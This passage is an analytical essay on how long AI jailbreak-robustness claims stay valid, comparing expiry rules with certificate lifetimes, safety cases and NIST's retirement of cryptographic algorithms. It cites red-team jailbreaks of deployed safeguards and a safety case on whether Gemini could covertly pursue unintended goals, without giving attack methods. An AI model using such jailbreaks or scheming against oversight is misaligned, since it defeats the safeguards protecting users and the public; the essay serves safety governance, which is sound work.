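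A study of how long robustness claims actually last would begin by listing the claims, with their dates, from every system card in a given period, so that famous failures did not dominate. It would leave out statements that no jailbreak can refute, such as OpenAI's description of its safeguards as its strongest to date, which only compares them with earlier ones. For each remaining claim, the researchers would look for the first valid counterexample. This would have to involve the same versions of the model and safeguards, in the same setting and with the access that the claim assumed, and meet the claim's own definition of success. Someone other than the claimant should judge whether it does.

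The researchers would also need to record when the attacker found the counterexample and when it became public. Anthropic, for example, knew of UK AISI's February attack before readers of its claims did. The claim was known to be false from the first date, but the public could have gone on relying on it until the second.

Many claims would still be unbroken when the study ended, and others would drop out because the developer had replaced the system. Leaving out all of these would make claims look too fragile, while counting them all as successes would make claims look too durable. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial or outlive it. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as that patient was under observation. For claims, the estimated share that survive to time t is

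S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one bracket for each time up to t at which any claim fails. Here n is the number of claims still under observation just before that time, and d is the number that fail at it.

Suppose a study follows ten claims for six months. Two fail after one month, so the estimated survival rate is 8/10, or 80%. After two months the developers replace three of the other systems, which leaves five claims under observation. One of these fails after four months, and the estimate falls to 80% × 4/5 = 64%. The last four are unbroken when the study ends. Counting the three replaced systems as survivors would have given 70%, and leaving them out entirely 57%.

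The method assumes that the claims that drop out would have failed at about the same rate as those that stay. That may be wrong here, since a developer might replace a safeguard because it has privately found a weakness. The study would also need to record how much effort people had put into attacking each system, because otherwise a claim that nobody had tested would look durable.

It is unclear whether anyone has done such a study. The retests of published defences come closest, but they show only that a defence had failed by a certain date. UK AISI measures time from when its experts get access to a model, not from when the developer publishes a claim. The records would also be hard to code, even for the best-documented claims of 2026. UK AISI's February attack probably broke an older generation of classifiers than the one in Anthropic's January claim, and OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards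 after the six-hour break.

Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended access on 12 June, so outsiders had three days to look for a counterexample before the model went offline. On 1 September the company wrote that it still had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5. A claim worded that way would have held for at least 84 days from launch, but the public could not use the model for at least two weeks of that time.

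## Expiry by date, by event and by warning indicator

Without good data on how long robustness claims last, anyone setting an expiry rule has to allow for being wrong. A claim can expire on a fixed date, after a named event such as the publication of a new kind of attack, or when a monitored measure crosses a limit (for example, more than 2% of test attacks succeed). Each rule fails in some cases that another handles well.

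### Where each rule fails

A fixed expiry date is the simplest rule. The certificates that websites use to prove their identity have one, and browsers warn visitors away from a site whose certificate has expired. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), companies that issue certificates and companies that make browsers voted to cut the longest permitted lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. One reason was that a certificate is accurate on the day of issue but becomes more likely to be wrong over time, and the same reasoning applies to safety claims.

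An expiry date can leave a claim unreviewed for too long when an attack arrives soon after a review. In the dated record of Anthropic's January 2026 claim, the assumed review date was 1 April. UK AISI announced its attack on 17 February, so readers would have waited six weeks to learn whether the claim still held. A date can also end a claim when nothing relevant has changed. HARICA, a Greek certificate issuer, raised this problem in its reply to Clint Wilson's *Discussion Period Begins* (2025), the post that opened debate on the ballot. HARICA pointed out that people change their names so rarely that passports and identity cards are valid for five to ten years.

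An event rule avoids both problems, provided somebody notices the event and acts on it. Certificate issuers already have such a rule and must revoke a certificate within 24 hours in some circumstances. The CA/Browser Forum nevertheless called it "untenable" to rely on revocation alone. Issuers do not revoke every faulty certificate and sometimes miss the deadline, and browsers cannot always tell whether a certificate has been revoked.

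AI safety claims have a similar problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. The update should reopen the application's safety claim, but the application's owner may not know about it. A jailbreak that criminals keep secret won't trigger a reassessment either.

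People can also disagree about whether an event matters. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the approach of DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. Under that standard, a relevant change voids a tool's approval unless the applicant shows that the approval is still justified. AI governance documents, by contrast, currently stay valid indefinitely unless somebody objects.

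An indicator can give warning before any harm occurs. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define one as a metric with a threshold and a stated amount of exposure. They imagine an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera, with a backup for when the camera system goes wrong. The backup worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, and the indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi runs. Operators then loosen the backup's settings to keep traffic moving, and it fails four times in ten runs. The estimated risk that an aircraft will leave the runway rises by about half. When the operators also delay the emergency brake, the risk rises to about 15 times the original. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety "practical drift", and it is hard to see without an indicator because every run so far may have ended safely.

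Indicators fail when they measure the wrong thing. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that BP executives had considered intervening there but held back because personal injury rates had improved. Those rates were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP also tracked, but did not manage, the number of incidents in which material escaped from the plant's equipment, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

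An AI developer could make the same mistake by watching how many dangerous requests its classifiers block. That number falls both when attackers give up and when they find a way past the classifiers.

### How much of the time a claim would be stale

A simple model shows how the rules compare. Suppose that attacks able to refute a claim arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, and that the claimant reviews the claim every T years. The chance that at least one attack has arrived by time t after a review is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to T gives the share of the time for which the claim is stale:

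stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

Engineers use the same formula for safety equipment whose faults stay hidden until someone tests it. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) gives a general version for several components, and the formula above is the single-component case.

Under an event rule, the claimant starts to reassess as soon as an attack appears and finishes d years later. The claim is sound for 1/r years on average and then stale for d years, which gives

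stale share = d/(1/r + d) = rd/(1 + rd)

The table uses an invented rate of two relevant attacks a year.

| Rule | Share of time stale |
|---|---|
| Yearly review | 57% |
| Six-monthly review | 37% |
| Quarterly review | 21% |
| Monthly review | 8% |
| Event trigger with a 30-day delay | 14% |

The event rule does better than quarterly review as long as the delay is shorter than about seven weeks.

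These figures are too optimistic because they assume that the claim is true on the day of publication, and the retests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that many claims are not. The figures also assume that scheduled reviews take no time and find every relevant attack, and that after each review the claimant fixes the safeguard or narrows the claim so that it is true again.

The assumption that attacks arrive independently at a steady rate may have the opposite effect, because one publication may prompt several more, and several attacks in the same week refute a claim only once. The model also measures time rather than danger. A working jailbreak may do more harm in a week on public forums than in three months when only its inventor has it.

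The 14% figure depends most on the assumption that the claimant notices every attack. If it misses one, no reassessment begins, and a purely event-based claim can stay stale indefinitely. Suppose the claimant notices nine attacks in ten, and each reassessment tests only the attack that prompted it. The claimant then misses 0.2 attacks a year, so the first miss comes after five years on average, and the claim is false from then on.

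A full review once a year limits how long missed attacks can leave the claim stale, because the review finds them too. The claim would then be stale about 21% of the time, with missed attacks accounting for about 9% and noticed ones for about 13%, including some overlap. Quarterly review gives the same result but requires four scheduled reviews a year instead of one. A claim with an event trigger therefore also needs a backstop date.

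*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example that combines expiry by date and by event. A fictional company, RobotCorp, lets an AI system merge changes into its code. The safety claim lasts three months. If the company changes the underlying model during those three months, for example from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the system loses its right to merge code until the company revalidates the safety case.

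### Which claims an attack affects

An event rule works only if the claimant can tell which claims an event affects. A safety case makes this possible by explicitly linking assumptions and evidence to the conclusion. Safety engineers call a finding that would undercut part of this structure a "defeater".

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a working universal jailbreak of the current system. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that the testers had only two days. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference from evidence to claim. UK AISI's February attack exposed such a flaw. It may have broken only the older classifiers, in which case it did not rebut Anthropic's January claim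 about the newer ones, but it still weakened the inference that a system human testers failed to break is safe against automated attacks. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also applies "undercutting" to inadequate evidence, such as tests of an earlier version of the system.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its developers refute each potential defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. Either decision can become outdated, so *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a short record for each defeater, with the reasons for including or dismissing it and the assumptions behind them. Suppose a company had dismissed automated attacks in 2025 because they required access to a model's internals. UK AISI's method does not require that access, so anyone who read the record in February 2026 would have known to reassess that decision.

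A defeater can also come from the developer's own plans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument relied on the model's limited stealth and limited awareness of its own situation. Some of the abilities involved also make a product more useful, so the reviewers expected the company to keep improving them, even though the safety claim depended on the model lacking them. They recommended that reviewers ask for a justification of how long a safety case stays valid, and that DeepMind's case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

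### Dynamic safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in other safety-critical industries, a safety case covers a system from early development to decommissioning. Keeping it current by hand is slow. In 2015, Denney, Pai and a colleague proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which monitoring the system in service prompts changes to the argument.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI by combining two methods from the self-driving car industry. The first is checkable safety arguments, which are written so that software can compare them with the current state of the system. If a developer replaces a model or a test score changes, the software can flag the claims that depended on the old model or score, and people then decide what to do. The second is the safety performance indicator from UL 4600, a safety standard for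 autonomous products.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) attaches each of these indicators to a particular claim in the safety case. When an indicator's metric crosses its threshold, engineers treat the claim as violated, look for the cause and respond, in the extreme case by grounding a whole fleet. A claim can also fail while its indicator looks normal.

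UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count past events such as accidents, from leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give warning before a serious loss. A company that follows the standard cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. For an AI model, confirmed cases of misuse would be a lagging indicator, and the time a standing red team needs to find a jailbreak would be a leading one. If a claim assumes that finding a jailbreak takes at least 40 hours, the developer could start reassessing when the time drops to 60 hours, before the assumption fails.

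Lee and colleagues apply the same approach to updates. The top claim in their template is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with a comparison to the previous version, indicators that have stayed within preset limits, and a record of who approved the revised case. Every piece of evidence has a time stamp, so a reader can see whether it predates the update.

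### Tracing one attack to the top claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) numbers each claim, so readers can trace the effects of an attack. The top claim, C0, is that a hypothetical developer's AI assistant does not increase the risk of a certain kind of large-scale harm above a threshold. C1 is that novices who get help from the assistant are the only serious route to this harm. C2 is that the risk from this route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards will remain in place.

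The evidence for C2 comes from a red team, whose members record how long they take to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer uses these times to estimate how much the safeguards would slow a novice down. As an invented example, suppose that a harmful project needs answers to 60 requests and that a novice can use three answers a day. With an unprotected model, the project takes 20 days. If each answer also takes ten hours of jailbreaking, the safeguards add 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days, and the project takes 95 days. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice's chance of success after those 95 days is the same as after 20 days with the unprotected model. Many novices would give up before then, which lowers the estimated risk.

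Now suppose that, four months after release, somebody publishes an automated attack that a novice can run for a few hundred dollars. Its effects travel up the argument:

1. C2.2.1.4 states that the red team's members are more competent than novices on average and have competitive resources. They ran their tests without the new tool, so a novice who has it may now do better than they did.
2. C2.2.1, the claim that the main evaluation does not overstate the safeguards' effectiveness, loses part of its support.
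3. C2.2 states that the evaluations give an upper bound on risk for the next month. The developer calculated that bound from the old jailbreaking times, so it is no longer reliable.
4. C2.3 states that the bound is below the threshold. Without a reliable bound, the developer cannot defend C2.3 or C2, and C0 has lost its support.

C0 may still be true, so the red team has to repeat its tests with the new tool. If the jailbreaking time falls from ten hours to 20 minutes per request, the safeguards delay the project by only 2.5 days, and the project takes 22.5 days instead of 95. The developer then recalculates the risk. If the risk is still below the threshold, the developer can confirm the claim with a later attack cut-off date. Otherwise, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

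The attack opens no new route to harm, so C1 still holds and experts do not have to repeat that part of the assessment. Whether C3 still holds depends on its wording. In one version, the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe promises that the safeguards will "maintain effectiveness", which the attack may directly refute. In the other, the developer promises only to keep the safeguards in place or improve them.

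The case also accounts for response time. Under C2.1, the developer corrects the problem within a month of identifying it. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to carry out their projects. A one-month repair is therefore fast enough if the developer notices the attack within the first two months. So their red team keeps working after release, watches social media for new methods and can buy jailbreaks on black markets.

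The same reasoning would not apply to harms that need only a few requests, since the damage could occur before anyone responds. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three months should not become a standard grace period.

### Cost, empty renewals and misleading indicators

Reviews take a lot of work. The outside review of DeepMind's case took six people a total of about four person-months, and it covered one argument about one model. Four such reviews a year would take about 16 person-months. HARICA made a similar objection to shorter certificate lifetimes, arguing that they burden every website owner because a few domains change hands. It wanted the industry to monitor changes of ownership instead. It supported a limit of 100 days but not 47. HARICA still voted for the ballot, and no issuer voted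 against it.

A claimant can save money by reassessing only the claims that a change affects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an updated component may need only a local check if it still works with the rest of the system as specified. A change to the boundaries between components may invalidate several claims.

Cheap partial tests also help, though less than one might hope, because the weaknesses they miss stay hidden until the next full retest. Suppose a developer does a full retest once a year and, at the end of each of the other three quarters, runs an automated set of attacks that reveals half of all new weaknesses. By Brissaud and colleagues' formula, with two relevant attacks a year, the claim would be stale 44% of the time, compared with 57% for the yearly retest alone and 21% for four full retests a year.

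Partial tests did much better in Brissaud and colleagues' own case study, a set of six oxygen sensors that works as long as any two of them do. The tests cut the set's average probability of failure to a fifth of what it had been. A developer with several layers of safeguards might see a similar benefit, but only if no single attack can defeat all the layers.

A regular deadline can also turn renewal into a formality. Two months before the Texas City explosion, consultants who had surveyed the staff warned of a "check the box" mentality, in which people completed a step and then paid no attention to the risk. HARICA pointed out that if a certificate issuer checks identities badly, repeating the check more often does not help. Renewing an AI safety claim by rerunning last year's attacks has the same problem.

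A useful renewal would name the new attacks that testers tried, give a later attack cut-off date and list the dismissed defeaters that the developer re-examined. *Assurance 2.0* recommends actively searching for defeaters to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An outsider could use the list to check whether the developer had done any new work. The burden of proof in DO-330 would also help, because a developer with nothing new to show would lose the claim.

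Companies also tend to measure what is easy to count and what they reward. At Texas City, injury rates were prominent in the bonus measures. In 2003 the site removed the completion rate for process-safety tasks from its bonus formula. The rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to that decision. Precise numbers can also mislead because people can manipulate measures of confidence to make a weak argument look rigorous, as *Defeater Cards* warns.

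Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One would flag any serious loss that occurred while every lower-level indicator looked normal, since that means the set is missing something. Another would flag violations that arrive faster than engineers can investigate them. An AI developer could apply the first idea to jailbreaks. If an outsider reports one while all the developer's internal measures are within their limits, the developer should revise the measures as well as the safety claim. Ratiu and colleagues call their list incomplete and have not yet validated it. Some of these monitors also signal a problem only after it has occurred.

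## How cryptography retires algorithms

Cryptographers have long combined expiry dates with event triggers. Standards bodies announce years ahead when an algorithm will lose its approval, and they can bring the date forward if someone finds a better attack. The best-known schedule comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for civilian US government agencies.

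### Claims measured in bits

A cryptographic claim consists of an algorithm, a key length and an estimate of how much computation the best known attack would take. Cryptographers express this estimate in bits. An algorithm with n bits of security takes about 2ⁿ basic operations to break, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, provides about 112 bits of security with a 2,048-bit key and 128 bits with a 3,072-bit key.

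These estimates have the same weakness as "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". Nobody has proved that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes 2¹¹² operations. The figure is based on the best attack that researchers have published after decades of trying. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that cryptographic "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

Measuring security in bits lets researchers restate a claim precisely when an attack improves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), an AI model developed the attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the estimated cost of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version of HAWK, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the middle one, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸²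 for the largest.

NIST's lowest security category requires an attack to take at least as much computation as finding the key of AES-128, a standard cipher, which NIST puts at about 2¹⁴³ operations. The attack on the middle version takes 2¹⁰⁸, so the claim about that version was false, even though 2¹⁰⁸ operations is still far more than anyone could carry out to forge a signature. HAWK's designers, who had known of the attack since June, withdrew the scheme within a day of publication. Cryptographers often call an algorithm "broken" as soon as an attack takes less computation than the security claim allows, which can be long before the attack is practical.

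### Status labels and dates

NIST gives each algorithm and key length a status, and *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) defines the main ones. "Acceptable" means approved. "Deprecated" means people may still use the algorithm but must accept some risk. "Disallowed" means they may no longer use it for the stated purpose. "Legacy use" means they may use it only on already protected data, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature. An algorithm can have different statuses for different purposes.

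A companion document, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), gives each key a "cryptoperiod", a planned lifetime after which its owner should replace it even if nobody has attacked it. For a private signing key, this is typically one to three years. The algorithm has to remain secure for as long as the data needs protection. A hospital that encrypts a record in 2027 and must keep it secret for ten years needs an algorithm that will be strong enough until 2037.

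*NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), a blog post, reproduces an older version of NIST's schedule. The table gives three of its levels.

| Security | RSA key length | Status for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1,024 bits | Acceptable through 2010, deprecated 2011–2013, disallowed from 2014 |
| 112 bits | 2,048 bits | Acceptable through 2030, disallowed from 2031 |
| 128 bits | 3,072 bits | Acceptable in 2031 and beyond |

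NIST can set dates for retiring algorithms far in advance because computing gets cheaper at a fairly steady rate. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same budget lets attackers break one more bit of security every two years, so moving from 112 to 128 bits offsets about 32 years of progress.

NIST is revising both documents. It published a draft replacement for the 2019 status list in October 2024, but the 2019 list was still in force in mid-2026, according to Encryption Consulting. The draft would raise the minimum security strength from 112 to 128 bits at the end of 2030 (Archer, *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*, 2024). NIST's *Comment on Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) proposes removing the dates from the key-management document and referring readers to the status list instead. Dates are easier to keep current in a single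 list, and the same is true of AI safety claims that developers repeat in a system card, a blog post and a conference paper.

A steady trend in computing costs can't predict a new kind of attack. A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography in use, at any practical key length. The 3,072-bit RSA key in the last row of the table therefore needs a separate deadline. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan for replacing these algorithms. Mercer (2026) reports in *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* that NIST will deprecate the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The five years in between give owners of older and lower-risk systems more time to switch. Certain important federal systems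 must switch by the end of 2030 for key agreement and by the end of 2031 for signatures.

Tables reproduced by NAESB, an energy-industry standards body, show that the 2024 draft of the report deprecated only 112-bit algorithms after 2030. Stronger algorithms would have gone directly from acceptable to disallowed. Mike Gardiner, replying to Moody's announcement of the draft (2024), thought it odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable a few months before banning it. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

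People may not be ready even after a long warning. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years. Mercer also cites an October 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office found that none of the 24 large federal agencies it reviewed had fully carried out three preparatory steps.

### SHA-1 and the long wait after a warning

SHA-1, published in 1995, is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures are usually computed from the fingerprint rather than the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. SHA-1's fingerprints are 160 bits long, so someone trying many files would expect to find a collision after about 2⁸⁰ operations.

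In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a way to find a SHA-1 collision, two inputs with the same hash, in about 2⁶⁹ operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ needed by brute force. Nobody had enough computing power to demonstrate it, but in 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. Barker and Roginsky's *Transitions* (2011) extended that deadline. It made SHA-1 deprecated for new signatures from 2011 through 2013 and disallowed after that, but still let people check old signatures.

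On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI released the first public SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The computation took about 2⁶³ operations. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public websites the month before. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin used less than $100,000 of computing to produce a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 for all purposes by 31 December 2030. Its notice for the draft status list includes a schedule for doing so.

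SHA-1's retirement will have taken almost 26 years from the first warning, even though NIST had already standardised a stronger replacement, the SHA-2 family, in 2002. The switch was slow because SHA-1 was built into devices and software that their owners could not easily update, and because two computers can use a new algorithm only when both support it. A website that moved early risked losing visitors with old browsers. For the first 12 years nobody could show an actual collision, which made the expense of switching hard to justify. Replacing SHA-1 was also less urgent for some uses, because a collision does not let an attacker match the fingerprint of a file that somebody else has already made.

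NIST's early warning still helped, because its ban on new SHA-1 signatures took effect three years before the first public collision. If NIST had waited for a demonstration, federal agencies would have started moving off SHA-1 only in 2017. An AI developer faces a similar choice about whether to wait when researchers describe an attack that should work against its safeguards but have not yet tested it.

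### The lattice results of November 2026

NIST's main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on some lattice problems. Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, who released their verdict on the day of publication.

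CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) finds that the attack requires vastly more computation against the two standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The attack matters because its running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The running time is roughly n^(c × log n), where n is the size of each building block of the lattice and c depends on how many blocks there are.

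The number of operations the attack needs grows slowly, but it is still impractically large at the sizes people use. Both standards have n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 8, so the formula gives 256^(8c), or 2^(64c). If c were 20, to take an illustrative value, the attack would take 2¹²⁸⁰ operations. CIRG reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be far below the real number for the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, and the attack's advantage appears only when the blocks get bigger.

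Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) said in a statement on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

The review confirmed the claim but reduced confidence that it will continue to hold. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and that Anthropic called itself "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. CIRG still advised continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources. It also recommended the highest security level each application can support, and systems whose owners can replace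 an algorithm quickly. A reassessment of an AI safety claim could likewise leave the claim in place but set an earlier review date.

### The findings that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the White House cyber office and two US security agencies announced a separate problem. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026), they disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms that should withstand a quantum computer.

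On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms or said how severe the weaknesses are.

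A rule that triggers reassessment only when an attack is published would have worked badly here. It would have reopened the claims about ML-KEM and ML-DSA on 30 November, and the review would have confirmed them. It would not have reopened the claims about older algorithms, although officials considered the unpublished findings serious enough to call for a faster switch. The lattice papers cast doubt on the replacements, so they would be an odd reason to adopt them faster, although Otto's report presented the NSA advisory as following those papers.

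The findings also put pressure on NIST's new schedule, which it published on 27 October with dates of 2030 and 2035. On 3 December, NIST said it was planning a "more aggressive" timeline (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*). The companies have not said when they made their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the October schedule was already out of date when it was published.

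Secrecy can give defenders time to prepare, and software companies often agree to embargoes for that reason, but Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that official silence also does harm. NIST's statement named no algorithms, so the public had to rely on hints. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. None of these accounts establishes what the companies found. Soghoian fears that the alarm will lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

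Google took a more useful approach by announcing that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop accepting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, and will show visitors a full-page warning instead. Johnson points out that Google did not explain why people should leave P-256, but website owners still learned which algorithm to replace and by when. A change of status can therefore protect people without a description of the attack.

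Such a change can still reveal something about the attack. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. He inferred that the secret finding might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. An AI developer that suddenly withdrew a claim about one safeguard would give attackers a similar hint. The risk is smaller if the developer can repair the safeguard within days, because attackers have less time to use the hint. A developer that learns of an attack privately therefore has good reason to start reassessing at once, and it can change the public status of its claim without releasing the method.

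### What AI developers could borrow

Status labels are the easiest part of cryptography's system for AI developers to copy. A system card is usually either online or replaced, and a "deprecated" label would let developers tell customers that a safety claim is in doubt before withdrawing it. NIST also gives a single algorithm different statuses for different uses, which would suit AI models because their safeguards may hold against requests about biology and fail against requests about other subjects.

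A retirement schedule announced in advance can set different dates for new and existing uses. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, while systems already in service have longer. An AI developer could similarly advise customers not to build new products on a doubtful safety claim, and give existing products a later deadline to stop relying on it.

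Independent review worked well for the lattice papers. CIRG had the results for two weeks before they became public, and its verdict gave readers a better guide than Anthropic's own opinion. The dispute over the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had less independent review, because Anthropic judged an attack on its own product. CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The same information about jailbreaks would make it much easier to tell a strong safeguard from one that few people had attacked.

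The review was easier to arrange in cryptography, however, because Anthropic was attacking someone else's standards, so it had little to lose from what outside reviewers found. A developer whose own safeguards have failed has a stronger reason to limit what reviewers see.

NIST also names a successor when it retires an algorithm, and it tries to test the successor thoroughly first. Dustin Moody, who leads its post-quantum work, told Johnson that every round of evaluation had removed at least one candidate because of newly found flaws. Even so, there are few successors. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are both based on lattices and that the non-lattice backup for key exchange is unfinished.

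Cryptographers can combine two algorithms that rely on different mathematics, and a well-designed hybrid of this kind stays secure unless an attacker breaks both. Layered AI safeguards follow a similar idea, but it is harder to show that they fail independently, because a single jailbreak may work against both a model and the classifier that monitors it.

### Where the comparison fails

AI developers have no accepted equivalent of bits of security, which measure how much computation it takes to run a known attack. UK AISI and others report how many hours experts need to find a jailbreak, which measures the effort of inventing an attack. A closer equivalent is the $330 cost of a run of UK AISI's automated attack against Constitutional Classifiers.

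Thresholds and safety margins are hard to set without a common unit. HAWK's designers could see that 2¹⁰⁸ fell short of the agreed minimum of 2¹⁴³ while their scheme was still impractical to attack. An AI developer that learns its model can now be jailbroken in 15 hours instead of 40 has no agreed minimum to compare that with. The developer also cannot extrapolate with any confidence, because attacks on AI models do not improve as steadily as computing gets cheaper.

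Another difference is that cryptographic algorithms are shared standards, while each AI company has its own classifiers. P-256 is the same curve in every browser, and its specification is public, so researchers anywhere can study it and their findings apply to everyone who uses it. Outsiders usually cannot inspect an AI company's classifiers, and a jailbreak of one company's system is a reason to test the others but doesn't show that they have failed. A central body could keep a list like NIST's only if it had access to every system and retested each one after every significant change.

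SHA-1 lasted so long partly because millions of separate owners had to update their equipment. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every customer at once, as OpenAI did several times after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards. Cryptography's long grace periods are therefore a poor precedent for hosted models. They are more relevant to models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

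The greatest difference between cryptography and AI safety is that a stronger AI safeguard may not exist when one is needed. SHA-2 was available before anyone had attacked SHA-1, and the post-quantum standards were ready two years before the warnings of December 2026. These replacements have drawbacks. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, takes 2,420 bytes, against 384 for RSA with a 3,072-bit key, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. But website owners can accept larger signatures and keep the service running. An AI developer may find that the only classifier able to stop a new attack also blocks too many legitimate requests, or that no classifier stops it. The developer would then have to restrict the model's dangerous capabilities, limit who can use them or accept a higher risk of misuse.

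## How software security reports and tracks vulnerabilities

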